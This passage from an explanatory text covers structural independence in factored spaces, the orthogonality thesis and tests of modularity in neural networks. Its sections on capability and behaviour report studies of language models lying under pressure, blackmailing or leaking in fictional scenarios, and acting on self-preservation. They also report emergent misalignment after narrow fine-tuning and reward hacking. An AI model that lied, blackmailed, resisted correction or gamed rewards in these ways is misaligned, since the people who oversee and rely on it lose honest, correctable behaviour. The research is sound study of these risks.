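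The hall lamp's history consists of the first three factors, and the kitchen lamp's consists of the first, fourth and fifth. Both histories include the first factor, daylight, so the lamps are not structurally independent. Given that it is dark, each history contains only the factor for what that lamp does in the dark, so the histories no longer overlap.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in a space built this way, structural independence between variables in the graph is the same as d-separation. They also prove that one variable is a direct or indirect cause of another exactly when its history is a strict subset of the other's. Daylight, whose history is a single factor, is therefore a cause of both lamps. Garrabrant and colleagues call this ordering by history "structural time", because a variable is never determined later than one whose history contains its own. Some factored spaces,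 such as the one for the marks, have independences that no causal graph can match, so the construction doesn't work in reverse.

### Which kinds of independence imply which?

The table below compares structural independence with the earlier notions. The comparison assumes finitely many values and a distribution that factorises over the space. "No effect" means that no intervention on either variable changes the distribution of the other.

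| Does this… | …imply this? | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural independence | Probabilistic independence | Yes | Separate groups of independent factors are independent. |
| Structural independence | Variation independence | Yes | Take the factors in X's history from a state where X = x, and the rest from a state where Y = y. |
| Structural independence | No effect | Not always | A drug dose that exactly matches the illness, described below. |
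| Probabilistic independence | Variation independence | Only if every value has positive probability | A heater that could run on high but never does. |
| Probabilistic independence | Structural independence | No | A and C when B is fair. |
| Probabilistic independence | No effect | No | The useful drug that showed no correlation with recovery. |
| Variation independence | Probabilistic independence | No | The lamps that follow the daylight. |
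| Variation independence | Structural independence | No | A and C, whatever the bias of B. |
| Variation independence | No effect | No | A and C when B is 1 with probability 51%. |
| No effect | Variation or probabilistic independence | No | The lamps on a changeover switch. |
| No effect | Structural independence | No | The lamps that follow the daylight. |

Variation independence, probabilistic independence and the absence of an effect do not together imply structural independence. When B is fair, A and C have all three properties but are not structurally independent.

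Structurally independent variables can still have a causal effect on each other if the factored space leaves out the states that an intervention would produce. Suppose doctors set each patient's dose X equal to the severity of the illness U, and recovery is Y = X − U + E, where E is an independent influence. The dose and the illness always cancel, so Y = E. The history of the dose is U and the history of recovery is E, so dose and recovery are structurally independent. Yet if doctors set the dose to x instead, recovery becomes x − U + E, and each extra unit of the drug improves it by 1.

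The space with factors U and E contains no state in which a patient gets a dose that doesn't match their illness. A space built from the causal graph contains such states, because it has a separate factor for recovery under each combination of dose and illness. In that space, the histories of dose and recovery overlap. Structural independence is then the same as d-separation, so it rules out an effect in either direction.

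In the smaller space, the doctors' practice and the formula for recovery are fixed, and only the probabilities of U and E vary. In the larger space, the practice and the formula vary too. An independence that is structural in the smaller space may therefore hold only for particular probabilities in the larger one.

### Rules for combining independences

The notions also obey different rules. In the table, X ⊥ Y means X is unrelated to Y in the relevant sense. The rules still hold if we condition on a further variable throughout.

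| Rule | Probabilistic independence | Variation independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y, then Y ⊥ X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Z given Y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction: if X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
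| Intersection: if X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Composition: if X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first four rules are the core of the set that Constantinou and Dawid prove for both probabilistic and variation independence. Because the notions share these rules, reasoning about one often carries over to another.

In the example of the mean, intersection fails for probabilistic and structural independence. It also fails for variation independence if the clerk's error is limited in size, because the average then restricts what the clerk could have entered. For probabilistic independence, intersection holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability. But if one variable is computed from others, some combinations are impossible, such as marks of 50, 60 and 70 with an average of 80. Garrabrant and colleagues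 therefore regard the failure of intersection as an advantage of their definition.

Composition fails for probabilistic independence in the encryption example, where the message is independent of the key and of the transmission separately, but the two together determine it. It also fails for variation independence in the staircase lamp example, because neither switch alone restricts the lamp's state, but both together determine it. Forré's more general notion of conditional independence satisfies neither intersection nor composition.

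Structural independence satisfies composition because the history of a pair of variables is the union of their separate histories. If X shares no factor with Y and none with Z, it shares none with the pair. The encryption example does not contradict this, because the message and the transmission share a source and so are not structurally independent. Mayer proves that, as a result, variables that are structurally independent in pairs are also jointly independent in every factorising distribution. Unlike with the other two notions of independence, checking pairs is therefore enough.

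### Infinite spaces

The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues covers only finite spaces, and an earlier example from Garrabrant shows how the result can fail with infinitely many factors. In an infinite series of independent coin tosses, let one event be "every toss lands heads" and another be "every toss lands tails". Both depend on all the coins, so their histories should overlap. But the first has positive probability only if the chance of tails shrinks quickly towards zero along the series, and the second only if the chance of heads does. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one event has probability zero whatever the coins' biases, which makes the two events independent in every factorising distribution.

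Mayer extends the theory to infinite spaces by choosing a reference distribution and considering only distributions that assign probability zero to the same events as it does. An event with probability zero then has an empty history, so the two events no longer contradict the theorem. Mayer also strengthens the result about accidental independence. If X and Y are not structurally independent given Z, the distributions that still make them independent given Z are "nowhere dense", meaning every open set of distributions contains a smaller open set in which X and Y are dependent given Z.

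The product requirement for conditioning is no longer sufficient in infinite spaces. Mayer's counterexample has two continuous factors, and each value of Z in the relevant region leaves four possible states, the corners of a rectangle. In a finite space, this would make the factors independent given Z. Here, Z stretches or squeezes different parts of the space by different amounts, so one corner gets less weight than the other three. With one choice of Mayer's constants, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 15/16. Independence requires the products of the weights at opposite corners to be equal, but they are 1 and 15/16. The definition therefore has to refer to probabilities as well as possible states, and Mayer leaves open whether some simpler criterion would do.

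### Which factors should one use?

Structural independence depends on the choice of factors. Every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, whose values are the possible observations. In this model, any two variables that can vary share that factor, so they are not structurally independent, even if they describe lamps in different countries. The theorem still holds, because every distribution factorises over a single factor, including distributions in which the lamps are dependent.

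A set of states can usually be factored in many ways. The four combinations of two lamps had only four factorings, but Garrabrant counts 1,681 for a set of eight states and more than 180 billion for sixteen. If the number of states is prime, only the trivial factoring exists. For example, the room with the heater and the safety cut-out has five possible combinations, so the set of combinations can't be written as a product of smaller sets.

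For this reason, a factored space model may have more states than observation can distinguish. We could model the room with two factors, the position of the heater's dial and whether the window is open, which give six states. Suppose the cut-out turns the heater down to low if the dial is on high and the window is open. When the window is open, we then observe the heater on low whether the dial is on low or high, so two of the six states look the same. The history of the heater's actual setting contains both factors, so it overlaps with the history of the window.

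Data can sometimes narrow the choice. If coin A is 1 with probability 60% and coin B with probability 70%, then A and B are independent, but C is independent of neither. The four combinations can be written as a product of two factors in three ways, and only the one with factors A and B fits this distribution. If both coins are fair, each pair of variables is independent, so all three ways fit equally well.

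Garrabrant suggests that this could help explain why some concepts are more natural than others, and applies it to a puzzle based on one by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and we call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Number and bleenness describe the symbol as completely as number and colour do. But if number and colour are independent and bleenness depends on both, we have a reason to treat number and colour as basic and bleenness as derived. As with the coins, this argument fails if both numbers and both colours are equally common, because bleenness is then independent of number and of colour.

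Histories can also give evidence about the direction of a cause. Suppose a shopkeeper tops up a till every evening, where V₁ is the cash left in the till and V₂ is the amount added, and in the records V₁ is independent of the total, V₁ + V₂. Mayer proves that if this independence is structural, and each variable in the causal model also has its own source of noise, then V₁ is a direct or indirect cause of V₂. The main step is that V₁ equals the total minus V₂, so every factor in V₁'s history must be in the history of the total or of V₂. V₁ shares no factor with the total, so its whole history must be in that of V₂. This fits a shopkeeper who chooses the next day's total without regard to V₁ and then adds whatever is needed to reach it. We could not infer the direction from a causal graph of V₁ and V₂ alone, because an arrow either way implies the same independences.

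The assumption that the independence is structural is as important here as faithfulness is for causal graphs. Two unconnected fair coins, A and B, would pass the same test if their exclusive-or, C, replaced the total, and the method would wrongly identify A as a cause of B. A researcher could detect the mistake by noticing that A and B are also independent. If both independences were structural, composition would make A independent of B and C together, which is impossible because B and C determine A.

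These methods are still at an early stage. Mayer calls the two-variable example a toy setting. Garrabrant notes that it isn't known whether any algorithm can always decide if a given ordering of variables follows from a list of structural independences. One could search larger and larger models for a counterexample, but nobody has found a limit on how large the models would have to be.

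## What does it mean to say that intelligence and goals are orthogonal?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that a mind of almost any ability could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis therefore allows for a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count grains of sand or make paperclips.

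Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where almost every point represents a logically possible agent. This is a claim of variation independence with exceptions, meaning that R(intelligence, goal) is nearly the whole of R(intelligence) × R(goal). The claim leaves open how many agents will exist at each point and whether an agent's goals would change if it became more intelligent. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might not be easy in practice.

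### The exceptions

Bostrom mentions some likely exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes from it goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, whether directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

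Removing goals from the range is a legitimate way to repair the claim. In the room with the safety cut-out, removing the heater's "high" setting makes the heater and the window variation independent, because the remaining four combinations are all possible. Armstrong also limits his claim to highly intelligent agents, so it amounts to saying that R(goal | high intelligence) contains almost every remaining goal.

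Armstrong's simplest argument concerns agents with a separate utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A designer could replace this function without changing how the agent plans. Neural networks and humans have no separate utility function, but he argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could give it any goal that some human has had, and human goals vary enormously.

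Armstrong also argues that if the orthogonality thesis were false of agents that could exist in the real world, there would have to be some goal that no training method or evolutionary pressure could ever instil in an efficient agent. Even a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources would fail to instil it. He finds this very hard to believe, though he concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents that people could build.

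His earlier online draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, distinguishes two ways to deny the thesis. "Incompleteness" means there are some goals that no superintelligence of human design could have. "Convergence" means all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis, but people who expect intelligent machines to become moral usually have convergence in mind.

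### Two stronger claims

The word "orthogonal" often suggests more than Bostrom's definition does. It can suggest any of these claims:

| Claim | What it asserts | Formal notion |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Almost any combination of intelligence and goal could exist. | Variation independence, with exceptions |
| Statistical | Among the minds that people will build, intelligence gives no information about goals. | Probabilistic independence |
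| Causal | Making a mind more intelligent leaves its goals unchanged. | No causal effect of intelligence on goals |

Intelligence and goals can be statistically dependent even if every combination of them is possible. For example, a hypothetical 10 × 10 grid has ten levels of intelligence and ten goals, numbered from worst to best for humanity. At least one system has each of the 100 combinations, so all of them are possible. But 99% of systems are spread evenly along the diagonal, so a system at level 3 nearly always has goal 3. Each diagonal cell contains 9.9% of all systems, and each of the other 90 cells contains about one system in 9,000.

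Intelligence and goals are variation independent in this grid, but anyone who knows a system's intelligence level can guess its goal with 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for a blind guess. If the diagonal ran the other way, the most intelligent systems would nearly always have the worst goal. The possibility claim is true with either diagonal, and would also be true if every cell held 1% of systems.

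The grid doesn't settle the causal claim either. Systems might lie on the diagonal because intelligence shapes goals, in which case a system upgraded from level 3 to level 10 would acquire goal 10. Or they might lie there because the developers who can afford to build level 10 systems prefer goal 10, in which case the upgraded system would keep goal 3 and leave the diagonal. Even if systems were spread evenly over the grid, upgrades could change goals, as long as they made good goals bad as often as they made bad goals good.

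### From possible to probable

Some critics say that advocates defend the possibility claim and then draw conclusions that need the statistical one. A typical argument is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal and that very few of those goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence would probably be deadly. This treats the goal as a random draw from all possible goals. But developers don't choose goals at random, and most of them want to avoid goals that would kill them.

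Suppose that only goal 10 in the grid is safe. A level 10 system then has a 99% chance of being safe with the original diagonal and about a 0.1% chance with the reversed one. Counting cells would give 10% in both cases. The possibility claim gives no reason to prefer any of these numbers.

The critics also blame the wording of the original papers. Armstrong's abstract, for example, describes goals and intelligence as "independent of each other", which sounds like a claim of statistical independence. He opens with a list of scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton). The list shows that great intelligence is compatible with very different characters, but a few chosen examples can't show how common each combination is.

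Defenders reply that the thesis has the narrower purpose of rebutting the view that intelligence guarantees good goals. Armstrong's draft begins with a note that the thesis is aimed at the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine", and is meant to make people who believe this argue for it. The published version tells AI designers to treat the thesis mainly as a warning that they will have to work on a system's goals as well as its intelligence. The possibility claim is enough for this rebuttal, because one possible counterexample refutes a guarantee.

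*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses Müller and Cannon's summary of the case for AI risk. The summary's premises are, first, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control and, second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. It concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The second premise claims only that such combinations are possible. That is strong enough if "risk" means only that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. If "risk" means that a catastrophe is likely, the argument needs further premises, for example about how hard it is to give a machine the goals its designers intend.

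### The moral realist's objection

Some moral realists reject even the possibility claim. Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. These realists argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral facts, as it would mathematical ones, and then act on them. If they are right, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, not just rare, and many cells at the top levels of the grid are empty.

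The objection requires both moral realism and the premise that any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise moral facts and be moved by them. Bostrom replies with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Likewise, a highly intelligent mind might lack whatever faculty would make moral facts compelling.

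Müller and Cannon respond that a superintelligence would surpass humans in almost every domain, including ethics, so it could question its own goals. Häggström agrees that it could, but argues that it would judge any change by the goals it already had. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep its original goal.

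A moral realist can answer that this assumes the point in dispute, that a mind can judge goals only by its current goals. Häggström accepts that moral realism leaves some questions open. The central disagreement is whether a mind could understand moral arguments as well as any human and still be indifferent to them. Armstrong notes that observation can't currently settle such disputes.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so it is inherently tied to values. It calls stories about paperclip maximisers highly unrealistic because they assume that the two are completely separate. But a common origin need not rule out any combination of the two, as with the lamps that follow the daylight, so the argument is a better objection to the statistical and causal claims than to the possibility claim.

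### Do more capable models behave better?

Researchers can test the statistical claim on existing language models, though only indirectly. They can't observe a model's final goals, so they measure behaviour such as lying and compare it with some measure of capability.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then gave them prompts that pressured them to say something else. A model counted as lying if its answer under pressure contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

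*Smarter models lie less*, an analysis of a later leaderboard for the same test, found the opposite. Honesty correlated at 0.52 with scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and at 0.15 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, though the second correlation could easily be due to chance. The two analyses used different models and different measures of capability, so it isn't clear why the sign changed. Both counted evasive answers as not lying.

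*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covered a wider range of behaviour. It tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including deception and resistance to manipulation. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not follow this pattern. Among the 19 models with a score on a general capability index, the factor correlated with that score at 0.72.

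*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with how often the models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones avoided these behaviors less often, but the relationship was much weaker after the researchers added more models.

| Measure of capability | Measure of good behaviour | Models | Correlation |
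|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Not lying under pressure | 27 | −0.60 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Not lying under pressure | 26 | 0.52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Not lying under pressure | 28 | 0.15 |
| General capability index | Common factor in 37 behaviours | 19 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge tests | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 |
| Knowledge tests | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 40 | −0.16 |

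In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models ran competing businesses and emailed each other. Their capability ranking had no detectable correlation with how often their messages were misaligned.

These results are evidence against a general claim that capability and behaviour are statistically independent, but they don't support any simple alternative. The relationship depends on the behaviour, the measure of capability and the choice of models, and may also depend on who trained them. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation averaged close to zero among models from the same developer, while models of similar capability from different developers behaved very differently.

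None of this tests the causal claim. Petrova and Burden point out that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once, which would make the behaviours vary together. Large developers may also spend more on both capability and safety, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. On the possibility claim, each model shows only that its own combination of capability and behaviour can exist.

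### Does changing one trait change others?

Bostrom gives an argument that supports the causal claim for some agents. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason to keep the goal from changing, even as it becomes more intelligent.

In exceptional cases, an AI's current goal gives it reason to adopt a different one. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that orders a paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find, but if it agrees, the stronger AI will make 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) presents its examples of goal change as counterexamples only to a strong version of the thesis, in which almost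 every pairing of intelligence and goal must be compatible in every environment. The examples don't rule out a weaker version, in which each pairing only needs to be compatible in some environment.

Bostrom's argument applies to agents that control their own goals. But developers change language models from outside by training them, and the effects can spread well beyond what the developers intended.

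The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained the model GPT-4o further on insecure code alone. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The code alone therefore does not explain the change.

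Other training data can have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on the MASK test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Domingues and colleagues ran a larger comparison of eight models and thirteen training datasets, using 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, and checked whether the models had simply become less competent. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff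 and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect varied across questions, and they could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence of a common source. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that were present before the narrow training. Blocking these directions during training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model without the narrow training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

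Because these are experiments, they are better evidence about causes than comparisons between existing models. They show that developers can't assume changing one trait will leave the rest unchanged. But they don't test the causal claim directly, because the narrow training was not meant to make the models more intelligent.

A direct test would also have to specify how to raise intelligence, because different methods may have different effects, as with total cholesterol. Giving a model more time to think leaves its trained parameters unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, changes them. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward became misaligned more broadly. The causal claim could therefore be true for only some ways of raising intelligence.

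## What must be shown before a neural network is called modular?

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from its inputs. Training sets the weights, or strengths, of the connections between neurons. A modular network has parts with separate jobs, so that an engineer could, for example, remove one ability and keep the rest. Researchers use at least four standards for this, which involve different kinds of unrelatedness:

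| What "modular" means | What should be unrelated | In which sense |
|---|---|---|
| The parts have few connections | One part's activity and another's | Causal separation, judged from the wiring |
| The parts respond to different inputs | One part's activity and the other part's inputs | Probabilistic independence |
| Someone can damage the parts separately | One part's condition and performance on the other part's task | Causal separation, judged by experiment |
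| Someone can change the mechanisms one at a time | How one part works and how another works | Causal separation and variation independence of the mechanisms |

A network can meet one of these standards and fail another. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, measure how few connections a part has by its isolation:

isolation = W_inside / (W_inside + W_crossing)

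W_inside is the total strength of the connections within a part of the network, and W_crossing is the total strength of the connections between that part and the rest. If no chain of connections leads from one part to another, changing the first cannot change the second. But both may receive the same input, so their activity can still vary together.

A part's selective responses don't show that the network uses it. The oil warning light in a car comes on only when the oil pressure is low, but removing the bulb makes no difference to the engine.

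### Changing one mechanism at a time

The standard of separately changeable mechanisms comes from causal modelling, where a variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. The joint distribution is a product of these mechanisms, as in the garden with the sprinkler. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write the effect of intervening on the mechanism of Xᵢ as:

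P_new(x₁, …, xₙ) = P̃(xᵢ | paᵢ) × ∏_{j ≠ i} P(xⱼ | paⱼ)

paⱼ stands for the values of Xⱼ's direct causes, and P̃ is the new mechanism. The intervention replaces one factor in the product and leaves the others unchanged.

In the house where the residents switch their lamps according to the daylight, the factors are P(dark), P(hall | dark) and P(kitchen | dark). If the hall's resident starts tossing a coin instead, only P(hall | dark) changes. The same distribution also equals P(hall) × P(kitchen | hall) × P(dark | hall, kitchen), but these factors are not mechanisms. The coin lowers P(kitchen on | hall on) from 82% to 50% and P(dark | both on) from 99% to 90%, although nothing about the kitchen or the daylight has changed.

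As *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out, variables such as the two lamps can be dependent even if all the mechanisms are independent.

Lange and Kording distinguish this standard from a statistical one, under which learning about one mechanism gives no information about another. Someone who finds an unfamiliar push button in a dark room will guess that it works the lights, because toggle switches do. The two mechanisms are similar, so knowing about one helps in guessing how the other works, but an electrician can still rewire one without touching the other. Lange and Kording also report the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's objection that many real systems have recognisable mechanisms that no physically possible intervention could change one at a time.

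An ordinary network easily meets this standard at the level of single neurons, because an engineer can change one neuron's weights without changing any others. Calling a network modular is informative only when the claim covers larger mechanisms, such as how the network does arithmetic, and practical ways of changing them, such as further training. Networks can fail the standard badly in these cases, as they did in experiments on emergent misalignment, where training models on insecure code also changed how they answered questions unrelated to programming.

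### What a double dissociation proves

The usual test for separate damage is the double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain injuries. Damage to part A impairs task A and spares task B, while damage to part B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

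Damage that impairs one task but not another is weak evidence of modularity, because the impaired task may just be harder. Suppose two tasks share a pool of 100 units of a resource, and one needs 60 units and the other 30. Losing half the pool will impair only the first task, but no loss from the pool could impair only the second.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that a double dissociation rules out any theory in which performance on both tasks depends on a single quantity p and neither score ever falls when p rises. In a double dissociation, task A goes worse after the first injury than after the second, so p must be lower after the first. But task B goes better after the first injury, so p must also be higher after the first, which is a contradiction.

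The proof doesn't rule out a single quantity that helps one task and harms the other. Suppose an orchid suffers below 18 degrees and a cyclamen suffers above 22. A single thermostat can then produce a double dissociation, because turning it down to 15 harms only the orchid and turning it up to 25 harms only the cyclamen.

Two tasks can show a double dissociation and still have something in common. If two lamps run through the same fuse, cutting the wire to either one leaves the other on. Similarly, two tasks in a network can share inputs or later stages that neither injury affects.

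Task B may survive damage to part A even though it normally relies on that part, because a backup compensates. *Systemic neuropsychology* lists such reorganisation among its alternatives to the modular interpretation. It also cites earlier work in which double dissociations arose in distributed networks with no clearly separable components.

People's memory for words and for locations shows a double dissociation, depending on which kind of distracting task they do at the same time. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced this pattern with a model that has no separate verbal and spatial modules, mainly by assuming that the tasks involve different features. A double dissociation therefore shows that two interventions have different effects, but identifying the system's parts takes further evidence.

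### Modules that are not groups of neurons

Testing neurons one by one, or in groups, can also miss modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) therefore looks for modules among combinations of neurons. Each pattern of activations across D neurons is a point in a D-dimensional space, and a module can be a subspace, meaning a set of directions in that space.

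They define three nested levels. To illustrate them, suppose that two neurons carry a quantity a, needed for task A, and a quantity b, needed for task B:

| Level | First neuron | Second neuron | How to recover a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | a | b | Read each neuron |
| Rotated subspaces | a + b | a − b | Take the sum and the difference, then halve them |
| Linearly separated subspaces | a + b | b | Subtract the second from the first to get a, and read the second to get b |

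In the second row, both neurons contribute to both tasks, but rotating the axes recovers a and b separately, apart from a change of scale. In the third row, no rotation separates them, because the combinations that isolate a and b are not at right angles. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation (counting reflections as rotations), and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map. A network that is modular at one level is therefore modular at every looser level.

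To find the subspaces, Saha and colleagues train a matrix Q that converts the activations h into new coordinates z = Qh. They divide z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. In recurrent networks, which process their input over a series of time steps, training minimises:

error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + λ × penalty

The functions f_A and f_B are simple linear readouts trained at the same time as Q. The penalty keeps Q to the permitted kind of map. For general linear maps, it limits how unevenly Q can stretch the space. This objective favors blocks that contain enough information for their own tasks, but it doesn't directly require the other block to be irrelevant to that task.

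They test that by ablation. At every time step they compute z, set one block to zero, convert back to ordinary activations and let the network continue. They then combine the losses of accuracy into a double dissociation index:

index = max[min(targeted losses) − max(collateral losses), 0]

A targeted loss is the fall in accuracy on the block's own task, and a collateral loss is the fall on the other task. Using the smaller targeted loss and the larger collateral loss prevents a good result from hiding a bad one.

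For example, they trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. With a linear map, the average accuracies were:

| | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The targeted losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here. The motion and colour blocks dissociate clearly, but the last row shows that both tasks also depend on the remainder, so a double dissociation doesn't exclude shared machinery.

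The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons that had each learned 11 tasks. Two of these were Anti, which is to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and DM1, which is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, which is never negative and has no upper limit, and others used tanh, which stays between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues had earlier found groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. By a measure that compares how much a neuron's activity varies during each task, 74% of softplus neurons specialised in Anti or DM1, compared with 30% of tanh neurons.

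| How the network was divided | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks therefore have parts that can be damaged separately, but these parts are not groups of neurons, and their separation is incomplete. A perfect split would score close to 0.8, because a random response would count as correct about 20% of the time.

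The softplus networks scored slightly lower with a linear map than with a rotation, although every rotation is a linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best division, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could split any network into modules. When they tried to separate DM1 from a version of the same task with a delay, or from one with an added cue about which stimuli to attend to, the index never exceeded 0.06. In the motion and colour networks, random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009 on average, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The modules therefore reflect something about the trained networks and tasks, not just the method.

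### Retrieval instead of ablation

The abstract of the same study reports that content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". The full text doesn't support this description, because the study used ablation only on the recurrent networks and tested the vision and language models by retrieval.

For vision, Saha and colleagues rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles. They trained Q to place images of the same scene close together in a content block, and images in the same style close together in a style block. For each test image, they found the nearest neighbours within each block. In Swin-Base with a linear map, neighbours in the style block were 16.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content block. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When Q could only reorder the neurons, both ratios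 were close to 1.

The language test compared paraphrases with sentences that had the same grammar but different words. In GPT-2 XL, reordering neurons did not separate syntax from meaning. A linear map scored 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning, where 1 would mean that the matching sentence was never found using the wrong block.

These results show that the blocks contain different information, which is a claim about selective responses. They don't show that the models use the blocks separately, or at all. One could test this by removing the content block and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but not textures, as Saha and colleagues propose for a next step.

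In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that abilities in language models can be damaged separately. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had two versions with different answers. They estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron.

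The most important 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks were in the same domain, and by 3.0% if they were not. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

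This is good evidence that some neurons matter much more to one domain than to others. The effect was smallest for social reasoning, at 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it. The pattern held for sets of up to 5% of the neurons, so it doesn't show how much the domains share the other 95%.

### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

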